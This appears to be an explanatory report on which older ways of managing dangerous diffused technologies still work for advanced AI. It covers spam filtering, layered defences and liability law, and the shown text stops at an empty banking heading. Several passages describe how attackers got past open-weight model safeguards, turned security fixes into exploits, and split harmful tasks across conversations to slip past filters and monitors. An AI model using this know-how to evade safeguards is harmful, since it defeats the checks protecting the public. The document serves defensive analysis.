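# Which ways of living with widely available dangerous technology still work for advanced AI?

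## Why might lessons from earlier technologies fail for AI?

A diffused technology is one so cheap and widely held that no authority can control who has it. Email is a clear case, and guns, radio transmitters, payment cards, hacking tools and made-to-order DNA come close to varying degrees. People misuse all of these, and societies have learned, with uneven success, to keep the damage tolerable through liability law and insurance, spam filters, identity checks, blocklists, paid investigators and the informal rules of professional communities. Advanced AI is now becoming a diffused technology too. Some of the older methods should still work for it, but others depend on conditions that AI changes, such as the time it takes a person to write a persuasive letter.

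Motor traffic is an example of such learning. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers, credits crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. These changes left cars available to the public, but they took decades, and people died on the roads throughout that time.

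### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition takes as fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it changes one of these, so neither counts as adaptation. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

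"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of events: someone develops a system, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation works on the last three links. In the paper's running example, a criminal tries to steal files from a company, such as an arms manufacturer, by using an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. Avoidance measures make the misuse harder or less attractive. The company can, for instance, make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find. Defensive measures, such as software that warns staff of a suspicious message, make the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive. Remedial measures limit the damage after a theft. For example, the company might have put false documents on its servers so that whoever buys the stolen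 files cannot rely on them.

Punishment counts as avoidance, even though courts impose it after the act, because the threat of it deters people beforehand. The scheme only classifies measures, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that the ones they list would succeed.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt by identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place, measuring the result and starting again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts wrote for governments, uses the word more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The broader sense is more useful because it includes absorbing harm and recovering from it. A hospital with a backup generator is better off during an attack on the power grid even if no one learns from the attack.

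*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. There is also disagreement over whether resilience should come first among strategies.

### How far capable AI has already spread

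All this would matter less if a few companies could keep the strongest systems to themselves, but they can do so only for some months. Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer's involvement. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send requests to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models were behind closed ones. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not closed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and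 DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best AI in existence.

How far open-weight models trail the leading models varies by skill. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older open-weight models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

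Safeguards do not make up for the short delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Their result calls for some caution because they work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. However, AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier open-weight models.

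Hardware requirements give only modest protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trail the leading systems by a year or less. Keeping a dangerous capability inside closed models therefore delays wider access to it, and much of the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

### What sets AI apart

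Older technologies share some of the following features with AI. Malware, for example, also leaves copies behind. But it is unusual for one technology to have all of these features.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because delisting it from a hosting site leaves the copies on private machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. A single model can also contribute to many kinds of harm. It can help with fraud, malicious code and questions about pathogens, and people use the same abilities for legitimate work.

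AI makes skilled help cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt by an open-weight model at a simulated network attack cost about $46. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the model completed only part of it. Defenders can automate their work too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Unlike a car crash, a single AI incident may do harm with no clear upper limit. The standard example is an engineered pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues also note that some cases of lost control over AI need not involve a "user", which leaves nobody to deter with the threat of punishment.

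### Five working conditions

To see which safeguards will fail for AI, it helps to list the conditions each one needs to reduce harm and check which of them AI removes. A list of differences between AI and older technologies does not show this. A safeguard survives if its conditions still hold or if someone can restore them. Five conditions recur across the older technologies, though few safeguards need all five.

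Liability and fines require someone identifiable who can pay. With a closed model, there is at least an identifiable company and usually a customer account. When one person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and another causes harm with the modified model, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should be held responsible.

Screening and monitoring need a chokepoint, a step that every attacker must pass and that someone else controls. For closed models, the developer's servers are a chokepoint. AISI observes that once a developer releases the weights, the options to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model are "lost permanently". Later chokepoints may remain. For example, someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence may still have to order DNA, and the supplier can check the order.

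A great deal of protection comes from obstacles that attackers cannot automate away, and much of it was never designed. Fraud, for example, required fluent English and an hour of patient correspondence, which kept many people out. AI most easily removes requirements for skill and labour. Obstacles such as the need for money, scarce equipment or physical presence should hold up better.

Defenders also need time to react. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the interval between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes for the Firefox browser to the flaws behind them, and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could then read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The delay between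 closed models and comparable open-weight ones helps defenders. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a closed model with strong hacking ability, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But those flaws must also be fixed, and the Firefox experiment shows how exposed users are while they wait for a fix to reach them.

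The last condition is that losses stay small enough to learn from. Road safety improved because society could survive each crash and engineers could learn from it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms from AI may be permanent if a process runs unchecked even for a short time. Trial and error is a poor way to manage harms of that kind.

People disagree about how close AI has come to that point. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's restricted model had leaked in April 2026. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light that October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, because the trouble had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products and might spread. That record is encouraging about hacking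 but has little bearing on biological weapons. A few quiet months are also little evidence about rare disasters, whose risk has to be calculated differently from that of everyday crime.

### The method applied to spam filtering

Content-based spam filtering, which judges an email by its text, makes a good first case because its history is long and its inner workings are simple. An early kind is the naive Bayesian filter. Its owner supplies a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, and the filter counts how often each word occurs in each pile, as *Spam filter analysis* explains. For a new message it multiplies:

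odds of spam = prior odds × (share of spam with word 1 ÷ share of legitimate mail with word 1) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

Suppose that "refund" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by ten. If "agenda" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, its presence divides those odds by ten, so a message with both words has the same odds as before. The filter is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another. A second technique computes short codes, called fingerprints, from the text of known spam and stores them in a shared database, so that one recipient's report protects the others.

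Spammers learned early to pad messages with innocent words, which exploits the cancellation in the example. They also broke up telltale words with punctuation. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* reproduces an advertisement for "medica.tions", a word for which a simple filter has no data. Defenders responded by building filters that read text character by character and by retraining filters. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes experiments in which frequent retraining made padding less effective.

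*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) remarks that blind mass-mailing, not content, makes a message spam. Both filtering techniques could use text as a clue because mass-mailers sent nearly the same words to everyone, since writing a new message for each recipient took too much work. A large language model, an AI system that produces text on request, removes that work. Fingerprints then match nothing, and the word counts drift towards those of ordinary mail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier findings that filters built on fixed features such as keywords do markedly worse on messages that a language model has rephrased.

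Defenders have language models too. In the same study, two of them were good at spotting phishing but struggled to tell spam from valid mail. This would be expected if the difference is not in the text, because an advertisement that a customer asked for may have the same wording as an unsolicited one.

Results on AI-written phishing are better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reviews a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. On 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails, it reached 91% on F1, a measure that falls when a filter misses attacks or raises false alarms. But the sample is small, and a fixed test set is easier to handle than an attacker who keeps rewriting emails until one gets through. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the robustness of such filters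 under attack as understudied.

The other conditions that spam filtering relied on have held up better than the cost of writing. Content filtering never needed an identifiable culprit, so it can stop a message from an anonymous sender or from a program that no one controls. Whichever model wrote it, every email must still pass through a chokepoint on the defender's side, the recipient's mail server. Both sides can now adapt automatically, so time to react depends on which adapts faster. Attackers who learn which messages got through can search for wording that works, while filters can continually learn new rules from incoming mail. When bulk advertising gets through, the losses are trivial, and each message that a recipient marks as spam becomes training data. Filtering therefore still works for bulk mail, provided that filters rely less on repeated wording and more on evidence about who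 is sending and how much.

Spear phishing is a harder case. One success may give an attacker access to a company's network, and a filter has few similar examples to learn from when a message is written for a single person. Training staff is a weak backup. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* cites a finding that people fooled by earlier campaigns were two to three times more susceptible to AI-written phishing, even after awareness training. The study from 2000 concluded that a Bayesian filter needs other safeguards. Against tailored messages, these are mostly outside the mail system, such as a rule that very few employees can open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

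## When do several imperfect safeguards add up to strong protection?

A layered defence arranges several imperfect safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them, as when a company puts an access rule behind its spam filter. Because layers can multiply one another's strength, four mediocre safeguards may together stop nearly all attacks. This works only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and many of those around AI share weaknesses.

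### Swiss cheese and nuclear reactors

*Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000), compcares the safeguards of a hospital or a power plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, trained staff and written procedures all have holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

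Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people who operate a system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Managers and designers create these conditions, which may go unnoticed for years. Latent conditions are especially bad for layering because one of them can open holes in several slices, as when a short-staffed team answers alarms late and skips its checks. Active failures can have the same effect when one group controls every safeguard. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off successive safety systems before the reactor exploded.

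Nuclear engineers call their version of layering defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels. Careful design and construction should prevent faults. Control systems catch the faults that occur anyway, and safety systems handle the accidents that designers foresaw. If those fail, operators try to keep a severe accident from getting worse, and emergency services outside the plant protect the public from any radiation that escapes.

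The IAEA report treats the independence of these levels as key and discusses what can destroy it. A fire, for example, can start an accident and also burn the equipment for stopping it, so plants keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Independent levels aren't possible for some failures, such as the sudden rupture of the vessel around the reactor core, so designers must make a single barrier as good as they can, through better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

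### The arithmetic of layers

The leak rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful attempts that get past it. Safeguards are independent if getting past one doesn't change an attempt's chance of getting past the next, and their leak rates then multiply. Four independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 attempt in 10,000.

A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of having spare safeguards. Reliability engineers often estimate the damage with the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the leak rate of each layer, *n* the number of layers, and β (beta) the share of each layer's failures that come from the shared cause. Then:

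combined leak rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here βq is the chance that the shared cause defeats every layer together, and the other term is the chance that all the layers happen to fail separately. If *q* is 10% and a tenth of failures share a cause, the chance that all four layers fail is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 1 in 100. That is about a hundred times higher than if the layers were independent.

| Number of layers | Leak rate if layers are independent | Leak rate if a tenth of failures share a cause |
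|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding similar layers beyond the third helps very little. Reducing the causes of failure that the layers share helps far more. If only 1% of failures share a cause, the same four layers all fail about 1 time in 900.

The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, calls it the most basic of its kind because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats the whole group. A real shared cause might defeat only two layers out of four. Engineers also tend to estimate β from checklists about a system's design, so the result roughly indicates where the weakness is but does not measure it.

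Very small leak rates are also hard to validate. The IAEA's advisers set a goal for future reactors of less than one severe core accident in 100,000 years of operation, with large releases of radiation at least ten times rarer. The agency's follow-up, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), repeats their warning that much smaller probabilities would be difficult to validate. Nuclear engineers are this cautious after decades of operating experience, so nobody should trust a calculation that a new stack of AI filters leaks one attempt in a million.

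Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply layering to whole societies. Their layers are prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, response, which keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, which lets humanity survive a global catastrophe. This is a much narrower meaning of resilience than the usual one. For a terrorist release of an engineered virus, prevention might mean stopping the terrorists, response might mean containing the outbreak, and resilience might depend on isolated communities that the virus never reaches. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

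p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, the formula holds even when the layers are not independent. The difficulty is in estimating them. A country whose prevention failed because its government was in disarray will probably respond badly too, so *g* should be higher than its record in ordinary emergencies suggests.

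The formula also helps decide where to spend money. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, which makes *p* 1%. Halving any one of them halves *p*. Taking ten percentage points off *c* also halves *p*, but taking ten points off *g* only lowers it to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability one can halve the most times. A large asteroid strike will almost certainly have global effects, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food than on containing the impact. A large budget usually does most good when spread over all the layers, because the cheapest improvements to each one run out. A small budget may be spent before they do, in which case it is better concentrated.

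Their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, though they stress that an event can weaken a layer without being a catastrophe itself. For example, in the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at a different airport. Diverted flights had crowded the airport where they collided so badly that planes could not use the separate taxi routes that normally kept them apart.

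### Language models that make the same mistakes

A developer of a closed AI model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter both users' prompts and the model's answers, and monitor conversations for misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of layering in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But several of these safeguards may themselves be language models, so the protection gained by adding a second model depends on how often it catches what the first one missed.

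In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

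More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models should therefore lower each layer's leak rate but raise the share of failures that the layers have in common, and this overlap would cancel part of the benefit.

These figures are only indirect evidence about safeguards. A filter that must either block or allow a request can miss an attack only by allowing it. The protection from two filters therefore depends on how often both allow the same attack, which agreement on wrong answers does not measure. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews, whereas in the simulation about 20% had none. Some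 of these applicants were surely a poor fit, so the gap is not all error, but it shows how much multiplying the individual rejection rates can underestimate the chance that every firm rejects the same applicant.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Hard questions also cause models to fail together, and the equivalent for safeguards would be an attack that every model finds hard to recognise. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen of the "co-failure ceiling" on combining 67 leading models, and another on panels of AI judges, titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Running the same attacks against different companies' filters would be even more informative, because it would test safeguards directly.

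A shared flaw can lie outside a model's judgement. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) trace common-cause software failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that carries it to several components. For two AI filters, the cause might be a gap in the training data, and the coupling might be that both companies adapted the same open-weight model. Finding the gap may be very hard, but building one filter on a different base model is straightforward.

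Safeguards that rely on the same cloud provider can also fail together. The IAEA follow-up report warns that small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failures, partly because they may share a control room. Similarly, a bank might run its email filter, fraud detection and staff alerts through one cloud provider. An outage or a thief with an administrator's password could disable all three, while a criminal could still run a downloaded model on a private machine.

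For open-weight models, possession of the weights is the common cause of failure. Anyone who has them can bypass or remove all four layers that looked separate on the developer's servers, so only safeguards outside the model remain.

### Attackers who learn

Reason devised the Swiss cheese model for accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the holes in the model open and close at random. The model has no place for deliberate action, but an attacker looks for holes and remembers where they were. *Hot cheese* notes a related criticism, that the model gives a static picture of complex systems.

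Layered safeguards protect much less if an attacker can tell which one stopped an attempt. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 possible combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, forty tries are enough to open it. Similarly, an attacker who knows which safeguard stopped them can work on that one until something gets through, keep what worked and move on to the next. Defenders can make this harder by giving the same response whichever safeguard blocked the attempt, limiting repeated attempts and investigating accounts that keep coming close. These measures don't help if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the safeguards.

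One method may also get attackers past several layers at once. Bengio and colleagues describe users who break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and ask about each in a separate conversation. Filters that judge one conversation at a time all have this blind spot, so adding more of them doesn't remove it. A monitor that compares conversations across an account could detect the pattern, unless the user spreads the steps over several accounts.

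Leak rates change as attackers learn. One project that Bengio and colleagues cite collected from the public more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train models to resist attacks they have seen, but attackers then look for new ones. A leak rate measured against last year's attacks will therefore be too low.

### What makes layers independent

Giving safeguards different owners protects against the Chernobyl problem, in which the same people could switch off every safeguard. An AI company under commercial pressure might loosen its refusals, filters and monitoring in the same month, but it has no control over the checks at a bank or laboratory supplier. A stolen password or corrupt employee can also compromise fewer safeguards when ownership is separate. However, owners know less about one another's near misses unless they arrange to share them.

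Safeguards are less likely to share a blind spot if they work on different technical principles. Suppose a criminal sends a convincing email to an employee of the arms manufacturer from the earlier example. If the email fools one language model, it may also fool a second. The rule that sensitive files open only with a colleague's approval does not depend on how convincing the email is. Simple rules can fail too, since the colleague may approve without looking, but these failures have little to do with those of a language model.

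Physical steps, such as ordering DNA from a supplier that can check the order, add an obstacle that software alone cannot overcome. A better AI model may make the instructions for a biological weapon clearer without making the materials easier to buy. This obstacle is only partly independent of AI, because an AI system could also help someone deceive a supplier, so physical checks are strongest when they rely on more than paperwork.

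Safeguards that look separate can all depend on the same final step. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they only detect or delay intruders and all need someone to respond. If no guards come, a second fence delays intruders but doesn't stop them. A company has the same problem if its five monitoring tools all send alerts to one overworked analyst.

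Defenders can check whether safeguards fail independently by running the same attacks against each one separately and counting how many get past more than one. If two filters each miss 100 out of 1,000 test attacks, independence predicts that about 10 will get past both. If 60 do, adding the second filter has cut the share of attacks that get through only from 10% to 6%. Defenders will not notice this overlap if they test only the combined safeguards or report only each filter's own score.

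### Cost and complacency

Every layer costs money and gets in the way of legitimate users. Content filters need extra computing power, and Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring for misuse can hinder useful safety research. Legitimate users are blocked more often when the safeguards make independent mistakes. Four safeguards that each wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests would together block nearly 19% if their mistakes were independent, but only 5% if they all made the same mistakes.

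Defenders can reduce these burdens by matching the layers to the danger. In the IAEA's 1996 report, the number and strength of a plant's defences depend on the amount and type of radioactive material it holds and how that material could spread. An AI company could likewise apply its full set of checks to a few areas, such as pathogens, and run most questions through only one light filter. Some layers can also send a suspicious request to a human reviewer without blocking it, although reviewers have limited time.

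Layered safeguards can also make people complacent. When one safeguard catches what another missed, no harm results, so people have little reason to investigate the failure, and flaws can accumulate unnoticed. People responsible for each layer may also take less care because they trust the other layers. James Reason observed that individuals "may forget to be afraid" and that it is unnatural to remain uneasy for long.

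The IAEA report states that having several elements of defence does not justify running a nuclear plant with one of them missing. James Reason describes organisations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that constantly rehearse failures and respond to a local mishap by looking for weaknesses in the whole system. An AI developer following these practices would record which layer stopped each attack, treat any attack that only the last layer caught as a near miss, and withdraw a service when an important monitor breaks.

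This is a good answer to complacency where organisations really behave this way, but it is not easy to copy. The organisations Reason describes had kept serious failures very rare for years while doing demanding work. AI developers release new models every few months, which changes where their safeguards are weak, and they compete with firms that may skip the rehearsals.

### Society as a layer

Bengio and colleagues describe societal resilience as a further layer of defence against harms that get past developers' safeguards. In the case of cyberattacks, for example, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password makes a break-in less likely. Dividing a network into sections confines an intruder who gets in anyway, and offline backups let the victim rebuild without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident helps others prepare for the next attack. An offline backup is also more independent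 of the developer's safeguards than another AI filter would be. It works whichever model wrote the malicious code, and an intruder cannot reach it over the network.

Resilience measures can also fail together when they depend on the same people or infrastructure. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, its airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with excellent backups may also recover slowly if it depends on the same few technicians as every other hospital in the region.

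Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The case for many measures draws on experience in fields such as disaster relief and public health. Which measures work may also depend on a country's languages, wealth and institutions.

Funding is growing from a low base. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants of up to £200,000 each for projects to protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes, only part of which is for AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI alone came to $33.9 billion in 2024. More money would not settle every question about effectiveness, because some of these layers are much harder to test than others. A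 hospital can run a drill to check whether it can restore its records from a backup, but a country cannot rehearse its response to an engineered pandemic at full scale.

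## Does making toolmakers and intermediaries pay for misuse reduce it?

Safeguards cost a firm money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, a gun maker that stops supplying a reckless dealer protects strangers but loses a customer. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can give the gun maker a financial reason to do it anyway. That reason is strong when a firm can prevent the harm, courts will hold it responsible, and it can afford the damages. Banks largely meet these conditions for payment scams. AI developers may meet them for everyday harms, but a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and courts may be unable to hold the developer of a downloaded model responsible at all.

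### What a firm stands to lose

A firm that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid. Suppose a measure costing $50 million a year cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces expected harm by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, which is ten times its cost. But a firm worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, whatever a court awards. The measure saves that firm only 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million a year, so the firm does better without it.

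This is the judgment-proof problem. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it could be held liable for, and its incentive to take care then depends on its own wealth:

value of a measure to the firm = fall in probability × the smaller of the harm and what the firm can lose

The firm in the example would need at least $10 billion in assets before the measure was worth buying. It also has little reason to make a disaster smaller, since a $10 billion accident and a $100 billion accident would both bankrupt it.

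Firms may escape paying for small harms too. If only a quarter of victims can identify the responsible firm, sue it and win, the damages it expects to pay fall by about three quarters. Winning is especially hard in misuse cases, because a criminal directly caused the harm and a court must decide whether the firm shares the blame.

### Firearms

In the late 1990s, American cities tried to make gun companies help pay for the misuse of guns. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Chicago argued that the industry's sales practices created a public nuisance and made the city spend more on police, firefighters and its public hospital. New Orleans objected to the guns themselves, because manufacturers had not adopted technology that would let only the registered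 owner fire them.

Congress ended most of this litigation in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, or PLCAA. The act generally bars civil suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. Supporters feared that one successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of 10 million injury and negligence suits over the previous decade had involved the gun industry.

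The act has exceptions, including one for defective guns. The most contested exception allows a suit if a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation led to the harm. Federal appeals courts ruled that general public nuisance laws do not count as such laws, but in 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that the state's law against unfair trade practices does. This allowed families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School to sue over advertising that they said promoted a Remington-owned brand's rifle for "waging war and killing human beings".

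The families and Remington settled for $73 million in 2022. By then Remington had filed for bankruptcy twice, so the money compensated the families but came too late to make the company more careful. The settlement may still have served as a warning to other gun makers. After the Connecticut ruling, California and New Jersey passed consumer protection laws that place duties specifically on the gun industry. These laws could make suits easier to bring, because courts have been more willing to apply the exception when a company broke a law written for firearms.

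The US Supreme Court first interpreted the exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, in June 2025. Mexico argued that manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. An appeals court had found the claim plausible, comparing the manufacturers to someone at the border who hands over guns, watches them pass to known cartel buyers and refills the order.

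The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. To aid and abet a crime, a company must take part in specific wrongful acts and want them to succeed. Failing to stop other people's crimes, or running an ordinary business that some customers abuse, is rarely enough. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and it said in its complaint that they treated rogue dealers like honest ones.

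Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author signed a brief supporting Mexico, argues that better evidence about individual dealers could still win a suit like Mexico's. Mexico is separately suing five Arizona dealers. But the test gives manufacturers little reason to find out what their dealers do, since it is hard to accuse a company of deliberate help if it never looks.

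*The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Gius, 2024) examines whether the threat of liability affected gun sales by comparing federal background checks, a rough stand-in for sales, before and after the act. With other factors held constant, the act was associated with about 42 more handgun checks a year per 1,000 people and no significant change in rifle and shotgun checks.

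That estimate is questionable. It is almost as large as the average number of handgun checks over the whole period, 45 per 1,000 people. The act took effect in every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with, and other national changes around that time could have contributed. The study also did not test whether gun crime rose.

Evidence about design and marketing is weaker still. Gius reports that some cities threatened lawsuits to press for changes in gun design, but does not measure whether the guns became safer. Giffords, which campaigns for gun control, argues in *How the Gun Industry Has Changed since PLCAA* that advertising became more extreme after 2005. Gius calls the evidence for more aggressive marketing anecdotal.

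Gun makers were easy to identify, and most could have paid some damages. Liability had little chance to influence them because Congress shielded them from most lawsuits over the misuse of their guns. An AI industry that feared ruin from lawsuits would have the same reason to ask for protection.

### Software and internet companies

Software companies have mostly avoided liability through contracts. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how they offer programs "as-is" and disclaim responsibility in terms that users must accept. American courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but those for software have largely survived.

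Careless software companies don't lose much business either. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore explain that buyers cannot tell secure programs from insecure ones, so they will not pay extra for security. A company that releases a product early and fixes it later may therefore beat a more careful competitor.

Section 230, a US law from 1996, also generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It does not cover software in general, and it may not cover a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model writes them.

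Courts have often protected intermediaries when no statute does. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court found the companies' relationship to the attackers too passive and distant to count as aiding and abetting, and relied on this decision two years later in the Mexico case.

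The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* went further in protecting companies that know about misuse. Music companies had told the internet provider Cox that particular subscribers were repeatedly downloading music illegally. Cox kept many of them connected, and a jury awarded $1 billion in damages. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that knowing about customers' copyright infringement is not enough to make a provider liable for it. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that copyright owners will find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do.

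All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two warned that the ruling would weaken a 1998 law. That law protects internet providers from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Providers accepted those conditions because they feared being sued without the protection. The two justices argued that providers have little reason to comply if they no longer face a realistic risk of being sued. An offer of immunity to AI developers who adopt good safeguards would have the same weakness, because it would attract only companies that expect to lose lawsuits without it.

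The European Union is moving in the other direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer still owes the full amount if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the defect, contributed to the damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) places the directive among reforms that respond to the difficulty of proving claims about opaque AI systems. The EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

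The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A criminal's successful use of a general-purpose model also does not prove that the model was defective, and courts will have to decide how much protection against misuse the public is entitled to expect.

### Banks and scam victims

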